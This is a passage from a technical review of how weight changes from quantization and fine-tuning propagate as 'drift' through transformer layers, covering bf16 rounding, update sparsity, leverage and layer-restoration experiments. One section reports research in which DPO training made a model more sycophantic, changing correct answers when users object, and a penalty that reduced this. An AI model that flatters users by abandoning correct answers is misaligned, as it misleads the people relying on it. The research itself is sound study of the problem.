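where Q_l comes from the newly rounded weights and G_l is the factor by which the layer multiplies the inherited part. Because R is a square, a = 1.05 in the worked example corresponds to G = 1.10. The formula leaves out any overlap between new and inherited errors, which makes it the equivalent of the independent case.

With the measured values of G_l and Q_l, the formula closely reproduced the drift in the actual models. The inherited part was larger than the new part in the early, middle and late thirds of the network. The small models amplified inherited errors throughout the middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or damped them slightly.

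The 14-billion-parameter model kept 88% of its above-chance benchmark performance after rounding, compared with 31% for the smallest model. Amplification explains only part of this gap, because rounding also introduced smaller new errors in the larger models.

### When later layers absorb the error

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of damping in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*. They rounded the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, which left a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 with the originals, a change of about 9.5%. Rounding changed the matrices of a randomly initialized model of the same shape by almost the same amount, but that model's final relative drift was 6.7 times as large as the trained model's, so the trained layers must have limited the drift.

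In the trained model, the error each layer added usually pointed partly against the drift from earlier layers. Over all 64 layers, this opposition cancelled 63% of the added error, measured by its effect on the squared relative drift. Updates that lengthened the residual stream cancelled another 18%. In the random model, the two effects together cancelled less than 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues then removed the opposition in layers 17 to 48. They turned the vector each layer added to the drift perpendicular to the inherited drift, kept its length, and recomputed the rest of the run from the modified stream. This made the final relative drift 2.9 times as large. When they instead reversed the added vector wherever it had opposed the inherited drift, the final drift was 8.4 times as large.

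They also separated each layer's response to its changed input from the direct effect of its rounded weights. The two were similar in size, but the response produced 99.9% of the cancellation. In the recursion, J_l δ_l damped the drift, while the new errors ε_l were on balance perpendicular to it. This fits the success of the formula used by Zhou and colleagues, which includes the response in G_l and assumes no overlap between the drift and the new errors.

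Averaged over three sets of text, the final drift was about 24.5% of the stream's length, and nearly all of it was a change of direction. After the final normalization, the vector that the model turns into predictions had rotated by 12.5 degrees on average. The most likely next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points. Most of these figures exclude the roughly 0.3% of positions where the damping failed and rounding badly distorted the stream's length.

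Later layers may not damp the effects of fine-tuning as they damp rounding errors. Unlike rounding errors, fine-tuning updates are chosen to change the model's predictions, and the updates in all the layers reduce the same loss. Their effects could align with one another, or lie in directions that later layers don't damp.

Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning changed the weights only about one-nineteenth as much as the rounding did, yet the final drift was more than four times as large. The two studies used different models and measured the drift at different tokens, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, results on rounding are poor evidence that small fine-tuning updates will fade.

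### How depth changes the total

A deeper network has more places for errors to enter and more layers that can amplify them. To study how these effects combine, Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, added independent random noise to every weight matrix and its input activations. The amplification G is the change in the model's predictions per unit of noise, when the noise is small.

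Since the errors are independent, their squared effects add. If each layer preserves the size of relative errors, G² grows in proportion to depth. In networks with skip connections, G² also grows in proportion to s², where s scales each layer's output before the network adds it to the stream.

Small MLP networks followed this law closely. G² rose by 18.8 per layer in networks without skip connections, and by 1.1 per layer in networks with skip connections and s² = 1/8. When s was proportional to one over the square root of the depth, G² did not grow. The networks without skip connections needed about 1.2 extra bits of precision for each doubling of depth.

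Pre-norm models get a similar benefit without scaling their outputs. If every layer writes a vector of about the same length, the stream's length grows roughly as √l, so layer l contributes about 1/l to G². These contributions add up so slowly that an independent 1% error in every layer's output would cause a relative drift of about 2.0% after 32 layers and 2.2% after 64. In a pre-norm image classifier, Tarawneh found almost no change in G between 4 and 64 layers.

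In GPT-2, a pre-norm language model, G fell from 7.3 in the 12-layer version to 3.4 in the 48-layer version. The deepest version also tolerated twice as much noise before its accuracy halved. But the deeper versions are also wider, so depth may not be the cause.

Tarawneh looked for the cancellation that Chen and colleagues found, but saw none in small MLPs or image classifiers. He did not report this test for GPT-2 or any other transformer. The cancellation may therefore depend on the architecture or on extensive pretraining.

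### How far the linear approximation reaches

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested the linear approximation when all the weights change at once. They added random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and ran it on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. They used the original model's derivatives to predict how the noise would change the score of each possible next token. This calculation accounts for the errors from every layer and how they carry through to the output.

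The table shows how often the approximation reproduced a change in the most likely token. The noise level is the standard deviation of the number added to each weight.

| Noise level | Token changes reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The percentages count only tokens that the noise really changed, so they don't show how often the approximation predicted a change that never happened.

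A typical weight is a few hundredths, so a noise level of 0.001 changes the weights by several percent. The weights changed by only 0.5% in Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning run, but the approximation would not necessarily work better for that run, because random noise spreads evenly over all directions, whereas training can concentrate its changes where they have the most effect. If the drift is as long as the stream itself, derivatives taken at the original activations are unreliable, however small the weight change that caused it.

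The limit also varies between models. For most of the language models that Tarawneh tested, G was nearly the same at noise levels of 0.2% and 1%, as a linear response requires. In the two smallest Pythia models, G differed between the two noise levels by a factor of 1.87 (70 million parameters) and 1.56 (160 million).

Dufour and colleagues also give indirect evidence about which weights pass errors on most strongly. They made many noisy copies of the model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of puzzles and combined their answers by vote. With noise in all the weights, this method raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%.

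They then restricted the noise to one component of the first layer. Noise in a matrix that writes directly to the stream, such as W_O, produced the full gain. Noise in the value or MLP input matrices produced 96% to 99% of it, and noise in the query or key matrices produced 85% to 89%. They attribute the smaller effect of queries and keys to the softmax, which weakens the perturbation. But the gain depends on how usefully the copies' answers differ, so it doesn't measure the size of the drift.

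A simple way to test the linear approximation on a particular fine-tuned checkpoint is to apply only half of the weight update and measure the drift again. If the drift is far from half its original size or points in a different direction, the approximation does not hold for the full update.

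## Why counts of changed weights can miss drift

The simplest way to measure fine-tuning is to compare two checkpoints weight by weight and find the share of stored values that stayed the same, called the update sparsity. This requires no test prompts, but it doesn't measure how large the changes are or how they align with a layer's inputs, both of which affect drift. Update sparsity also depends on the checkpoints' number format, because rounding can hide a small update.

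### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include preference methods such as DPO. In the ten pairs of their main comparison, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, as did 53.2% in another model reported in an appendix. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

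The type of training matters less than these ranges suggest. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT on answers sampled from the model, 91% of the weights stayed the same, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left about 7% unchanged. They conclude that the number of changed weights depends mainly on how closely the training data match what the model already produces. The ranges also overlap in Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Sparsity Curse*, where 60% of the weights stayed the same in one SFT model and 47% in one reinforcement-learning model.

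Both studies treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bf16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so a weight this small can change without being counted. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead treated two bf16 weights as equal only if their stored values were identical. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from unusually long training runs.

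The table compares the two approaches on the same checkpoints. Mukherjee and colleagues produced the stricter figures for the first four models by repeating their count with a tolerance of 0.00000001. For the last two models, the looser figures come from Wu and colleagues, and the exact figures come from *The Path Not Taken*.

| Model and training algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact |
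|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, GRPO | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B, GRPO | 70.3% | 45.5% |

For Eurus, the stricter comparison raises the share of changed weights from 4% to 28%, although the two checkpoints are the same.

### Sparse updates can reach every output

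Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights in similar proportions across nearly all layers and matrices, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed. Unlike LoRA updates, which have low rank, these updates had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, so they could change a matrix's output for inputs in almost every direction.

Sparse updates can have full rank. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries, but the update has full rank. Rounding can also raise an update's rank because it drops some entries and enlarges others, so the stored update can have nearly full rank even if the update computed during training did not.

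A sparse update can also change every output of a matrix. Suppose 5% of the weights change in a matrix with 4,096 inputs, or about 205 weights per output. Suppose also that a typical weight is 0.02, a typical input is 1 and each change is 0.00012, the gap between neighbouring bf16 values near 0.02. If the changes have random signs, each output moves by about 0.14% of its typical size. If each change has the same sign as its input, the same number of changes moves the output by 2.0%, 14 times as far.

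### How rounding hides an update

Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight for the optimizer to update, and rounds this copy to bf16 each time it runs the model. Between each power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 0.000122 apart.

Suppose the stored weight and its master copy both start at the bf16 value nearest 0.02, and every step raises the master copy by the full learning rate of 0.000001. The stored weight stays the same for about 60 steps, until the master copy has moved 0.000061 and passed the halfway point to the next bf16 value. The stored weight then jumps to that value, a change of 0.000122, which is twice as far as the master copy has moved.

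Larger values have wider spacing and need more steps. The table assumes that every step has the same size and direction.

| Starting value | Distance to the next bf16 value | Steps before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | About 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | About 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | About 980 |
| 1.0, moving down | 0.0039 | About 1,950 |
| 1.0, moving up | 0.0078 | About 3,900 |

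Real updates often change direction, so most weights take longer than this.

Measurements during training confirm that an update can change few bf16 weights while changing nearly all the 32-bit ones. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-bit and bf16 copies of a 30-billion-parameter model under five reinforcement-learning setups. In an average step, 99.4% to 99.7% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights did. In one of these runs, 2.4% of weights changed per step when rounded to FP16, which has finer spacing than bf16, and 0.07% changed when rounded to the coarser FP8.

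Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found the same pattern in five smaller models. About 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. At the learning rate they used, 0.000003, 95% to 98% of the weights were large enough that a typical step would usually not change the stored value.

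These counts are for single steps. More weights change over a whole run, because the master copy accumulates movement and different weights cross a midpoint at different times. *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.4% of bf16 weights still had their original values after one step and 98.8% after four.

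The rounding rule also affects the count. Nazemi and colleagues tested stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. After 30 steps in the same direction, the master copy of a weight near 0.02 has moved a quarter of the way to the next bf16 value. For the same 32-bit update, stochastic rounding would change about a quarter of such weights, while ordinary rounding would change none.

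### Why normalization gains appear not to change

At a learning rate of 0.000001, a gain of 1.0 needs thousands of steps in one direction before its bf16 value changes. Many reinforcement-learning runs are much shorter. In 400 steps, the gain could move by about 0.0004, a fifth of the distance it needs to round to a lower value. Stored gains may therefore look unchanged partly because bf16 is too coarse to record such small changes. This is an inference from the number format, not a measurement of the gains in 32 bits.

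Wu and colleagues found that normalization layers hardly changed in SFT models either, although SFT changed most other weights. Rounding to 16 bits could explain this. SFT typically uses larger learning rates than reinforcement learning, and at a rate of 0.00001, a weight near 0.02 needs about 6 steps to change, while a gain of 1.0 needs 195 to 390. But training may also push the gains up at some steps and down at others, so that they barely move even in 32 bits. The 32-bit counts from Hu and colleagues don't show which explanation is right, because they combine all the weights and gains are a tiny share of the total.

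Comparing the master copies of the gains before and after training would show directly whether the gains changed. Another test would use a model that stores each gain as an offset from 1. A gain of 1.02 would be stored as 0.02, and that stored value could change after about 60 steps instead of 3,900. If the stored gains changed in that model but not in an otherwise similar one, the storage method would be the likely reason for the difference.

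Any movement that rounding hides may not matter much. If every gain stays within 0.04% of its original value, the earlier formula limits the rotation of any concept at a single read to about 0.02 degrees. The rounded model doesn't contain even this small change.

### The stored model and the master copy can behave differently

An update that rounding removes has no effect on the bf16 model, so all of that model's drift comes from the weights that did change. The 32-bit model can drift differently, so measurements on one copy don't necessarily apply to the other.

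Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, showed that a step too small to change most stored weights can greatly change the 32-bit model's behaviour. On 64 logic puzzles, a single step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bf16 model stayed at 0.19 for three steps. The size of this jump may be unusual, since a bf16 model with stochastic rounding reached only 0.51 on held-out puzzles by step 9. Gao and Gao estimate that in longer runs the bf16 model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind its master copy.

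Some training setups keep no master copy, so an update that rounds away is lost for good. A weight near 0.02 would then never change at this learning rate. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that training this way froze 36% to 99% of a small model's weights, depending on the learning rate.

A similar loss occurs when developers merge a LoRA update into a bf16 model. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged an update into a 120-billion-parameter model to improve its work as a coding agent. Only 2.6% of the weights in the adapted matrices changed. The stored change was 34% as large as the trained update and pointed in a quite different direction (cosine similarity of about 0.26). Drift measured before the merge may therefore differ from drift in the merged model.

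The stored change was about 0.003% of the size of the adapted matrices, but the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. Sandha and colleagues rounded the merged weights at every training step, so training optimized the part of the update that would survive rounding. After merging, an ordinary LoRA update kept the same share of its size and had a similar cosine similarity to the original update, but it lost most of its benchmark gain. The share of an update that survives and its overall alignment with the original therefore don't show whether the useful part survived.

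### Which weights change

Separate training runs tend to change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance. They suggest that reinforcement learning consistently updates a particular subnetwork of the pretrained model.

To test this, they repeated training with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the first models or better, and 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Every weight matched to within 0.0001, but this is weak evidence because, at the learning rate they used, a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in one direction to move that far. Two runs could match at this tolerance because the weights moved little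 in either.

Rounding may explain part of the overlap between runs. Runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights, and these need the least movement to change their stored values. *The Path Not Taken* reports that reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than expected by chance. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning away from the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, and that rounding only makes this pattern visible. They found that the changed weights form stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of W_O. These rows and columns correspond to coordinates inside the attention heads. Rounding could produce similar stripes if the weights for some coordinates are smaller than those for others,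 so the stripes alone don't show where the 32-bit updates were largest.

Training methods also differ somewhat in which parts of the model they change. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed weights throughout the transformer layers but few in the token embeddings or the output matrix. SFT also changed much of the output matrix. Matrices with similar counts of changed weights can still move different distances. In most of the distilled reasoning models that Shao and Wu studied, the attention output matrix W_O moved further than any other type of matrix.

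### Weight changes with no drift

Some weight changes have no effect on the model at all. If W_Q is multiplied by a number c and W_K is divided by it, every attention score stays the same:

(c W_Q x̂_i) · (W_K x̂_j / c) = (W_Q x̂_i) · (W_K x̂_j)

With c = 2, W_Q doubles and W_K halves. Every nonzero weight in both matrices changes, by 100% in W_Q and 50% in W_K, but the attention weights, the head's output and the residual stream stay the same. For this to hold, any query and key biases must be scaled in the same way as their matrices, and query heads that share a key matrix must all use the same factor.

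The factor c still cancels if the model rotates queries and keys by position, because scaling and rotation can be applied in either order. Without position rotation, any invertible matrix M can replace c, with W_K multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. W_V and W_O allow the same kind of paired change, as described earlier.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. Neither change affected the model's outputs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers, but it stayed high in the other layers.

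They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where updates occur. But rotating the matrices also changes which entries are small, so rounding could explain the result too. Either way, the positions of the changed weights depend on how the matrices are written as well as on what the layer computes.

Ordinary training probably doesn't move weights far in directions that leave the loss unchanged. Plain gradient descent steps have no component along these directions. Adam's steps can have one because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, and weight decay can add another. To avoid counting such changes, researchers can compare the product W_O W_V for each head instead of comparing W_O and W_V separately. For queries and keys, the corresponding product is W_Qᵀ W_K, with the position rotation between the matrices if the model uses one. Folding the normalization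 gains into the weights first removes a similar ambiguity between gains and weights.

### Leverage

Weight distance can also make an update look less important than it is. Shiromani introduced a measure called leverage, which compares an update's effect on the model's predictions with that of a random update of the same size. It uses the KL divergence between the next-token predictions before and after the update. For a small update Δ to weights θ, this divergence grows with the square of the update's size. Dividing by that square gives

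c(Δ) = ½ · average of Var(JΔ) / (‖Δ‖ / ‖θ‖)²

Here JΔ is the first-order change in the logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token. The variance is taken over possible tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and the average is over positions in a fixed text. Leverage is then

ρ = c(Δ) / c(random update)

A leverage of 1 means the update affects predictions no more than a random one. Because the divergence grows with the square of the change in logits, a leverage of 1,452 means the update changes the logits about 38 times as much as a random one.

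The table gives leverage for released models. The last column compares each update with a copy that keeps the size of every weight's change but randomizes its sign.

| Training stage | Leverage | Effect compared with the random-sign copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, long stretches | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| SFT | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| RLVR from a base model | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| RLVR after DPO | 410–665 | 264–533 |
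| DPO | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |
| OLMo-2-1B, DPO | 1,452 | 1,012 |
| OLMo-2-1B, RLVR | 563 | 474 |

The random-sign copy changes exactly the same weights as the real update and has the same weight distance. But for the DPO update to OLMo-2-1B, the real update affects predictions about 1,000 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Most of the effect therefore depends on how the changes combine, which neither a count nor a distance can measure.

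Leverage is the effect per unit of squared weight change, so high leverage doesn't mean a large total effect. The SFT updates changed the weights by about 15%, while DPO changed OLMo-2-1B's weights by 0.085%. Multiplying leverage by the square of these changes gives about 0.13 for SFT and 0.001 for DPO. By this rough estimate, SFT's total effect was about 100 times larger. The estimate treats random updates as equally disruptive in different models, and the formula may not hold for a change as large as 15%.

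In controlled experiments on small models, Shiromani found that leverage usually fell as SFT and DPO moved the weights further. When both had changed the weights by about 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. Leverage also depended on the training recipe. Repeating the released DPO recipe for OLMo-2-1B reproduced its leverage to within 4%, while a simpler DPO recipe gave about a fifth as much at the same weight distance.

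Removing many of the individual changes can have little effect on predictions. Rounding the repeated DPO run to bf16 returned 48% of the weights to their original values but changed the leverage by only about 3%. Shiromani also tested a method called DARE, which keeps each weight change with probability p, divides the kept changes by p and discards the others. For small updates, the resulting divergence from the fully tuned model, as a share of the divergence that tuning caused, is approximately

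(1 − p) / (p ρ_sign)

where ρ_sign is the value in the table's last column. For the RLVR update to OLMo-2-1B, keeping 10% of the changes should produce a divergence of 1.9% by this formula, and the measured value was 2.0%. Even keeping 1% produced a divergence of only 22%. SFT updates, which have much lower ρ_sign, did not survive the removal of 90% of their changes.

All these results concern predictions, so they don't measure drift in the residual stream. Predictions can change with no drift, as in the earlier example of the final normalization gain. An update can also cause large drift in a middle layer that later layers partly cancel, or that the output matrix turns into only a small change in the logits. A corresponding measure of drift would replace the logits in JΔ with the residual stream at a chosen layer, and the variance with the squared length of the change.

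## Tracing drift to a group of weights by restoring or swapping it

To find which weight changes caused the drift, researchers restore one group of weights in the tuned model to its values from before fine-tuning, run the same text through the model again and measure how much of the drift disappears. This is a more direct test than comparing the two checkpoints, which shows only which weights changed. It involves no training, so it needs only the two checkpoints and a fixed set of inputs.

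### Scoring a restoration

Let Δ be the common shift between the original model and the tuned one at some point in the network, and let Δ_r be the common shift that remains after the restoration. A simple score is

share removed = ‖Δ − Δ_r‖ / ‖Δ‖

This score also counts changes in the shift's direction. Suppose Δ is (10, 0) and restoring a group leaves a shift of (5, 5). The difference, (5, −5), has length 7.1, so the score is 71%, even though the remaining shift is also 7.1 long. Counting only the part of the difference that lies along Δ gives 50%.

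The reverse test puts one group's tuned values into the original model and measures how much drift the group produces alone. Restoration instead measures how much of the drift depends on the group while the rest of the update is in place.

Because changes to W_V and W_O can partly cancel, as can changes to W_Q and W_K, each pair should move together in either test.

### New facts that hide old ones

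Palit and colleagues used restoration to study spurious forgetting, in which a model stops recalling facts that its weights still hold. They trained a small transformer, with eight layers and no MLPs, on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and each attribute had 127 to 221 possible values. The researchers split these values into two halves, using one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. The model learned to recall both groups perfectly.

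The researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of 500 new people whose values all came from B's half, without any of the old biographies. Recall of A's facts fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly to 29% after 1,200 steps. Recall of B's facts stayed mostly intact. When the new people's values came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly, without a sudden drop.

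At the lowest point of the collapse, 86% of A's facts still had the correct answer ranked first among the values in their own half. The model could still tell A's facts apart, but it now ranked answers from the other half higher.

To separate the two kinds of drift, Palit and colleagues recorded the vector that enters the output matrix just before the model predicts each answer. They averaged its change over all of A's facts about the same attribute to get the common shift. This shift grew quickly, peaked around the bottom of the collapse and then shrank partway, while the input-specific drift mostly kept growing. When they subtracted the average change from the logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

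They then restored one group of weights at a time at the lowest point of the collapse. The table gives the share of the common shift that each restoration removed, measured by the simple score above. The second model is the same except that it has MLPs.

| Weights restored | Model without MLPs | Model with MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Value-output | 84% | 47% |
| MLP | – | 46% |
| Query-key | 11% | 3% |
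| Token embeddings | 2% | Under 2% |
| LayerNorms | 1% | Under 2% |
| Output matrix (control) | 0% | – |

The output matrix comes after the point of measurement, so its share of the drift must be zero. The other shares in the model without MLPs add up to 98%, as they would if the groups contributed almost independently and in nearly the same direction. At step 200, after the recovery, the value-output weights still accounted for 85% of the drift.

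The data may partly explain why the query-key weights had a small share. The new biographies used the same sentence templates as the old ones, so the model could learn them without much change in which tokens it attends to. Fine-tuning on a new format could increase that share.

The LayerNorm gains contributed little to the drift in this run, but they also had little room to change relative to their size. The peak learning rate was 0.0000375, so 50 steps of Adam could move a parameter by about 0.002 at most. That is 0.2% of a gain of 1, but 5% of a weight of 0.04.

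### Normalization matters even when its gains don't

Restoring the LayerNorm parameters tests only the gains and shifts. Normalization also divides each vector by its RMS, and this step has no weights to restore. To study it, Palit and colleagues used the two-layer model without gains described earlier. It computes

h = W₁k, then softmax(W₂ · h / RMS(h))

Here k is a vector that represents the question. The vectors for different questions share a component of strength α. When all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, the new facts initially push W₁ in similar directions, and because of the shared component, this shifts the hidden state of every old fact.

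As this common shift grew, normalization rotated the old states towards it. The average cosine similarity between the old states rose from 0.06 to 0.54 at the lowest point of the collapse, and the normalized parts that distinguished one fact from another shrank by about a third. Simple geometry gives nearly the same numbers. If the distinguishing parts are perpendicular and have length 1, a common shift of length 1.08 raises the cosine from 0 to 0.54 and scales those parts down to 68%.

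Normalization later helps to reverse the shift. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of each fact's individual part, and let d be the width of the model. The shift then changes at approximately the rate

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^{3/2}

The margin γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. The margin γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts, and it starts negative because the model confidently predicts wrong answers for the new facts. A longer shift scales these wrong predictions down, which lowers the loss, so the shift grows.

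Once the model has learned the new facts, γ_ind is positive. The long shift now scales down correct predictions, so training shortens it, and many of the old facts become readable again. By then γ_sh is close to zero, because the shared direction can select the correct half of the vocabulary but not the correct answer within it.

Without normalization, the rate is αγ_sh, so nothing counteracts the shift. In the simulations, the old facts never recovered. Recovery was incomplete even with normalization, partly because fine-tuning had also shifted W₂ toward the new answers. Freezing W₂ during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

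### Removing one direction from a pretrained model's update

The small transformers learned from data designed to produce a common shift. Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on 422 real facts, and it initially recalled 87% of them. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or on real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

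The old facts appear in many different prompts, so there is no natural set of activations to average. The researchers edited the weights instead. In the two-layer model, the part of the update that all new facts share is rank-one, and it dominates the update early in training. They therefore removed the top singular direction from the update to each of OLMo 2's 112 attention and MLP matrices. This direction accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update.

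| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged. The edit also did more than undo some of the training. When both models recalled 34% of the new facts, which were about real products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, compared with 73% for the unedited model.

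Training on invented people eventually brought back some of the old facts, but training on real products never did. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the product names. A car's name can suggest its maker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose an answer and training doesn't remove it. However, the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

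The edit changed both the attention and MLP matrices but not the normalization gains, so it doesn't show which group accounts for the shift in OLMo 2. The 84% figure for value-output weights applies only to the small model without MLPs.

The share of drift an edit removes can also differ from the share of behaviour it restores. In that small model, removing the top direction of each update undid only about a quarter of the common shift but raised recall from 12% to 57%. The common shift had left the old answers only slightly ahead of a new answer, and the input-specific drift had put many of them behind it, so removing part of the common shift was enough to recover many of them.

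### Swapping whole blocks of layers

A block swap replaces all the weights in a range of layers, so it locates a change by depth but not by type of weight. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) swapped blocks in both directions between base models and their supervised fine-tuned versions. In OLMo-2-13B, swapping the first 20% of layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.001. Swapping the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

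Zhao and colleagues describe the changes as marginal but see a consistent pattern across models and datasets, in which the middle layers tolerate swaps best. The evidence for this model and test is weak, because the standard error of one accuracy score is about 0.004 even on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

The last layers had only a small effect, even though drift was largest there. In OLMo-2-32B, the average activation moved by less than 1 unit through most of the network, but this shift rose steeply over the last five layers, to more than 12. The pattern of similarities between inputs changed much less. CKA, a measure of this pattern that ignores shifts shared by all inputs and equals 1 for identical patterns, fell only from above 0.98 to about 0.94. Much of the late drift may therefore have been a shared shift, although these two measures don't give its exact share.

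A swap is easier to interpret when the two models clearly behave differently. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy as how often a model changes its answer to a factual question after the user objects. Ordinary DPO training made OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic. Another run on the same data penalized the model when its preference between two responses depended on a sycophancy direction at layer 17, which kept sycophancy near its level before DPO.

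They then replaced blocks of the ordinary DPO model with the corresponding blocks of the penalized model. Swapping a single layer achieved at most 20% of the reduction in sycophancy, while swapping five adjacent layers achieved up to 76%. The best groups of five ended at layer 17 or 18. Swapping a single layer after layer 17 did not reduce sycophancy. Every hybrid's average score on six benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the DPO model's.

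The penalty could have made earlier layers write less along the sycophancy direction, or made later layers respond less to that direction. The swaps support the first explanation, and the two models' weights also differed most in the earlier layers. But Fel and colleagues measured the hybrids' behaviour rather than their drift, and they moved each layer's attention, MLP and normalization weights together.

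### Why the shares may not add up

Suppose fine-tuning changes two groups of weights, A and B, and the changes together produce a drift of 10 along some direction. How much drift is removed by restoring either group to its original values depends on how the groups interact.

| How the groups combine | Drift from A alone | Drift from B alone | Restoring A removes | Restoring B removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
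| Independently | 6 | 4 | 60% | 40% |
| Each strengthens the other | 4 | 3 | 70% | 60% |
| They overlap | 9 | 8 | 20% | 10% |
| They oppose each other | 14 | −4 | 140% | −40% |

When the groups strengthen each other, the shares add to 130%, because restoring either group removes the drift that needs both. When they overlap, the shares add to only 30%, because either group can produce most of the drift without the other. When the groups oppose each other, restoring B makes the drift larger. This would appear as 40% removed in the simple score, which measures a length and so cannot be negative.

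Normalization can itself make the effects of weight groups overlap. Suppose two groups each add the same common shift of length 1 to a state whose individual part also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the shift. If normalization scales the total to length 1, the shift's length is 0.71 with one group and 0.89 with both. Either group alone produces 79% of the full effect, so restoring either one removes only 21%.

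Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found strong overlap in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the last six layers of its image transformer on several classification tasks, then ran both tests. The table shows each result as a share of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning.

| Task | Lost when value-output weights are restored | Recovered by value-output weights alone | Lost when MLP weights are restored | Recovered by MLP weights alone |
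|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 0% | 81% | 2% | 99% |
| Satellite images | 2% | 87% | 5% | 96% |
| Aircraft | 14% | 43% | 29% | 68% |

On the charts, neither group would seem to matter if we used restoration alone, but in the reverse test their combined share of the gain is 180%. Accuracy also hid part of the effect. Restoring the value-output weights left accuracy at 98.5%, but the correct answer's average lead over the best wrong answer fell from 7.6 to 6.1. Measuring drift directly avoids this problem because drift has no threshold.

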